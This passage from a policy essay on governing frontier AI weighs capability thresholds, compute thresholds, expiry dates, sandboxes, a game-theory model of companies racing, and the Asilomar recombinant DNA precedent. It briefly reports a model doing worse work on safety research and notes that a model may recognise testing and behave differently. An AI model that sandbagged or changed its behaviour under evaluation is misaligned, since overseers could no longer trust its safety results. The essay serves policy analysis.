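
An if-then threshold commits a developer or regulator in advance to having certain protections in place if a model can do a certain thing. Xavier recommends triggers that take effect automatically when an ability or a pattern of incidents appears. They suit company policies and technical standards because engineers have to revise the tests often.

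A risk threshold fails if nobody specifies where it is. Anthropic tested whether experts working with its Mythos 5.2 model could produce dangerous biological designs. Graders estimated that the experts' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its next biological threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it.

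Amodei argues that policies should be flexible because fixed ones can commit a company to the wrong measure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answers that a policy the company can change at any time is a plan, not a commitment. British company law offers a possible compromise, since listed companies must either follow a code of good governance or explain publicly why they departed from it. A law could similarly require each developer to publish a numerical threshold in advance and, if a model passes it, either apply the protections or explain to a regulator why the threshold was wrong.

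Computation thresholds determine which developers a law covers. They are convenient because a company knows how much computation it is using before anyone has tested the model. But Xavier points out that developers now gain much of their models' ability from further training and from letting models reason for longer, so a figure for the first stage of training captures less and less of that ability. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to change the measure itself as well as the number. That suits a regulator acting under a statute, because legislators can define the purpose, such as covering any model that could cause mass casualties, and the regulator can adjust the figure and publish its reasons.

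Expiry dates suit laws that rest on a disputed forecast. A strict rule that ends after three years should make its supporters show that it is still necessary, but legislators often renew such laws out of habit. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date works best alongside a reporting duty, so that legislators have evidence to consider when they decide whether to renew the law.

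A regulatory sandbox is a trial scheme in which a regulator lets a few companies test a product under supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. It suits products whose harms the regulator can notice and reverse, such as a program that wrongly rejects loan applications, but not a model that might cause its worst harm the first time it fails.

Community norms also contribute, because researchers' habit of publishing failures supplies methods that regulators later use. No law required OpenAI to publish the finding that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on safety research. A company can stop publishing such results when they become embarrassing, so the law should eventually require companies to report important categories of failure.

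### How long will the race last?

The right rule may also depend on how long companies will race one another. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, models development teams that choose at each step whether to take safety precautions. A team that skips them works s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses its winnings. The model is an evolutionary game, in which teams copy whichever strategy does better.

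In a short race, the prize for finishing first matters most. Two careful teams are equally likely to win, so each can expect half the prize. Two careless teams are also equally likely to win, but they finish s times as fast and lose their winnings with probability p. Teams are therefore better off as a group if all are careful when s(1 − p) is less than 1, or p is greater than 1 − 1/s.

Individual teams reason differently, because a careless team beats a careful one and takes the whole prize. If a team races once against a careful team and once against a careless one, it earns half a prize in total by being careful and 1.5 × s(1 − p) prizes by being careless. Carefulness therefore spreads by itself only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, this threshold is about 78%, while the earlier one is about 33%.

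| Chance of disaster | What teams choose | What is best for the teams as a group | Effect of a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skip precautions | Skip precautions | Slows progress for little gain |
| 33% to 78% | Skip precautions | Take precautions | Makes the teams better off |
| Above 78% | Take precautions | Take precautions | Changes little |

In this version, a disaster hurts only the careless team. If it also harmed the public, as an AI company's disaster certainly could, a rule would become worthwhile well below 33%.

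In a long AI race, the steady income along the way matters more than the final prize. Han and colleagues found that, under some conditions, teams in such a race are more careful than is good for the group, and a government would do better to encourage them to take risks. Regulation that helps in a two-year race can therefore do damage in a twenty-year one.

Nobody knows which kind of race the AI companies are in. Han and colleagues had no data on real races and treated their model as a guide to reasoning, so the percentages are only illustrations. Their 2022 follow-up let teams choose whether to make a binding promise to act safely, and penalised those who broke it. This produced good outcomes in all the short races they modelled, without the harm that blanket penalties sometimes caused. California's SB 53 resembles that design, but it lets developers promise much less than the safe conduct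 that teams in the model commit to.

### Recombinant DNA: strict first, then looser

Biologists once had to govern a danger that nobody could measure. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had found an easy way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species, and many laboratories could soon have done similar work.

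| Date | Step | Level |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Berg and ten colleagues publish a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments | Community norm |
| February 1975 | About 150 people, mostly biologists, meet at Asilomar in California and agree that most work can resume under safeguards | Standard |
| June 1976 | The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issues guidelines that its grant holders must follow | Standard, with loss of funding as the penalty |
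| February 1977 | Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, passes its own rules | Law |
| 1977–78 | Congress debates several bills and passes none | Failed attempt at law |
| December 1978 | The NIH loosens its guidelines | Standard |
| Early 1980s | The NIH exempts most experiments | Standard |

The scientists at Asilomar matched the safeguards to their best guess about how dangerous each kind of experiment was. Low-risk work needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice, and the riskiest work they allowed needed sealed rooms. They advised against a few experiments altogether. They also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, which was a good precaution because it would limit the damage whether the danger was large or small.

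In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the usual laboratory strain of the gut bacterium E. coli could not cause an epidemic. Government scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which caught the virus far less readily than mice exposed to the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules step by step as such results came in. Because the rules were not set by statute, Congress did not have to amend the law each time.

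The process had critics. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and hardly anyone at the meeting represented the public. Some saw the guidelines as a way to keep legislators from intervening. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to copy the insulin gene, broke the guidelines by using a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. The researchers destroyed the result and repeated the work with approved material. The public learned of the breach only later, from a journalist.

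Asilomar followed the strict-then-relax policy of the worked example, and it is good evidence that such a policy is possible. It is weaker evidence that scientists can contain a serious danger, because the danger in this case turned out to be small. Researchers who were willing to follow the rules for a few years might have resisted them if the results had been alarming and the rules had become permanent.

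AI is a harder case. Unlike a laboratory mouse, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so reassuring results are weaker evidence of safety. Biologists could also design bacteria that died outside the laboratory, but a stolen model can run on other people's computers. And commercial pressure was still slight in 1975. Genentech, which would develop bacterial insulin, was founded the following year.

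AI's lack of a funder like the NIH may matter most. A biologist who broke the guidelines could lose the grant that paid for the laboratory, whereas frontier developers raise their money from customers and investors. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to the same conference centre, where they drew up 23 principles for safe and beneficial AI. Thousands of people signed them, but signatories faced no penalty for ignoring them. Computing power is probably the closest thing AI has to a research grant, because most developers rent much of it from a few large companies. Governments could require those companies to rent computing power for the largest training runs only to developers that report incidents and allow outside inspection. They could drop the condition if the evidence proved reassuring.
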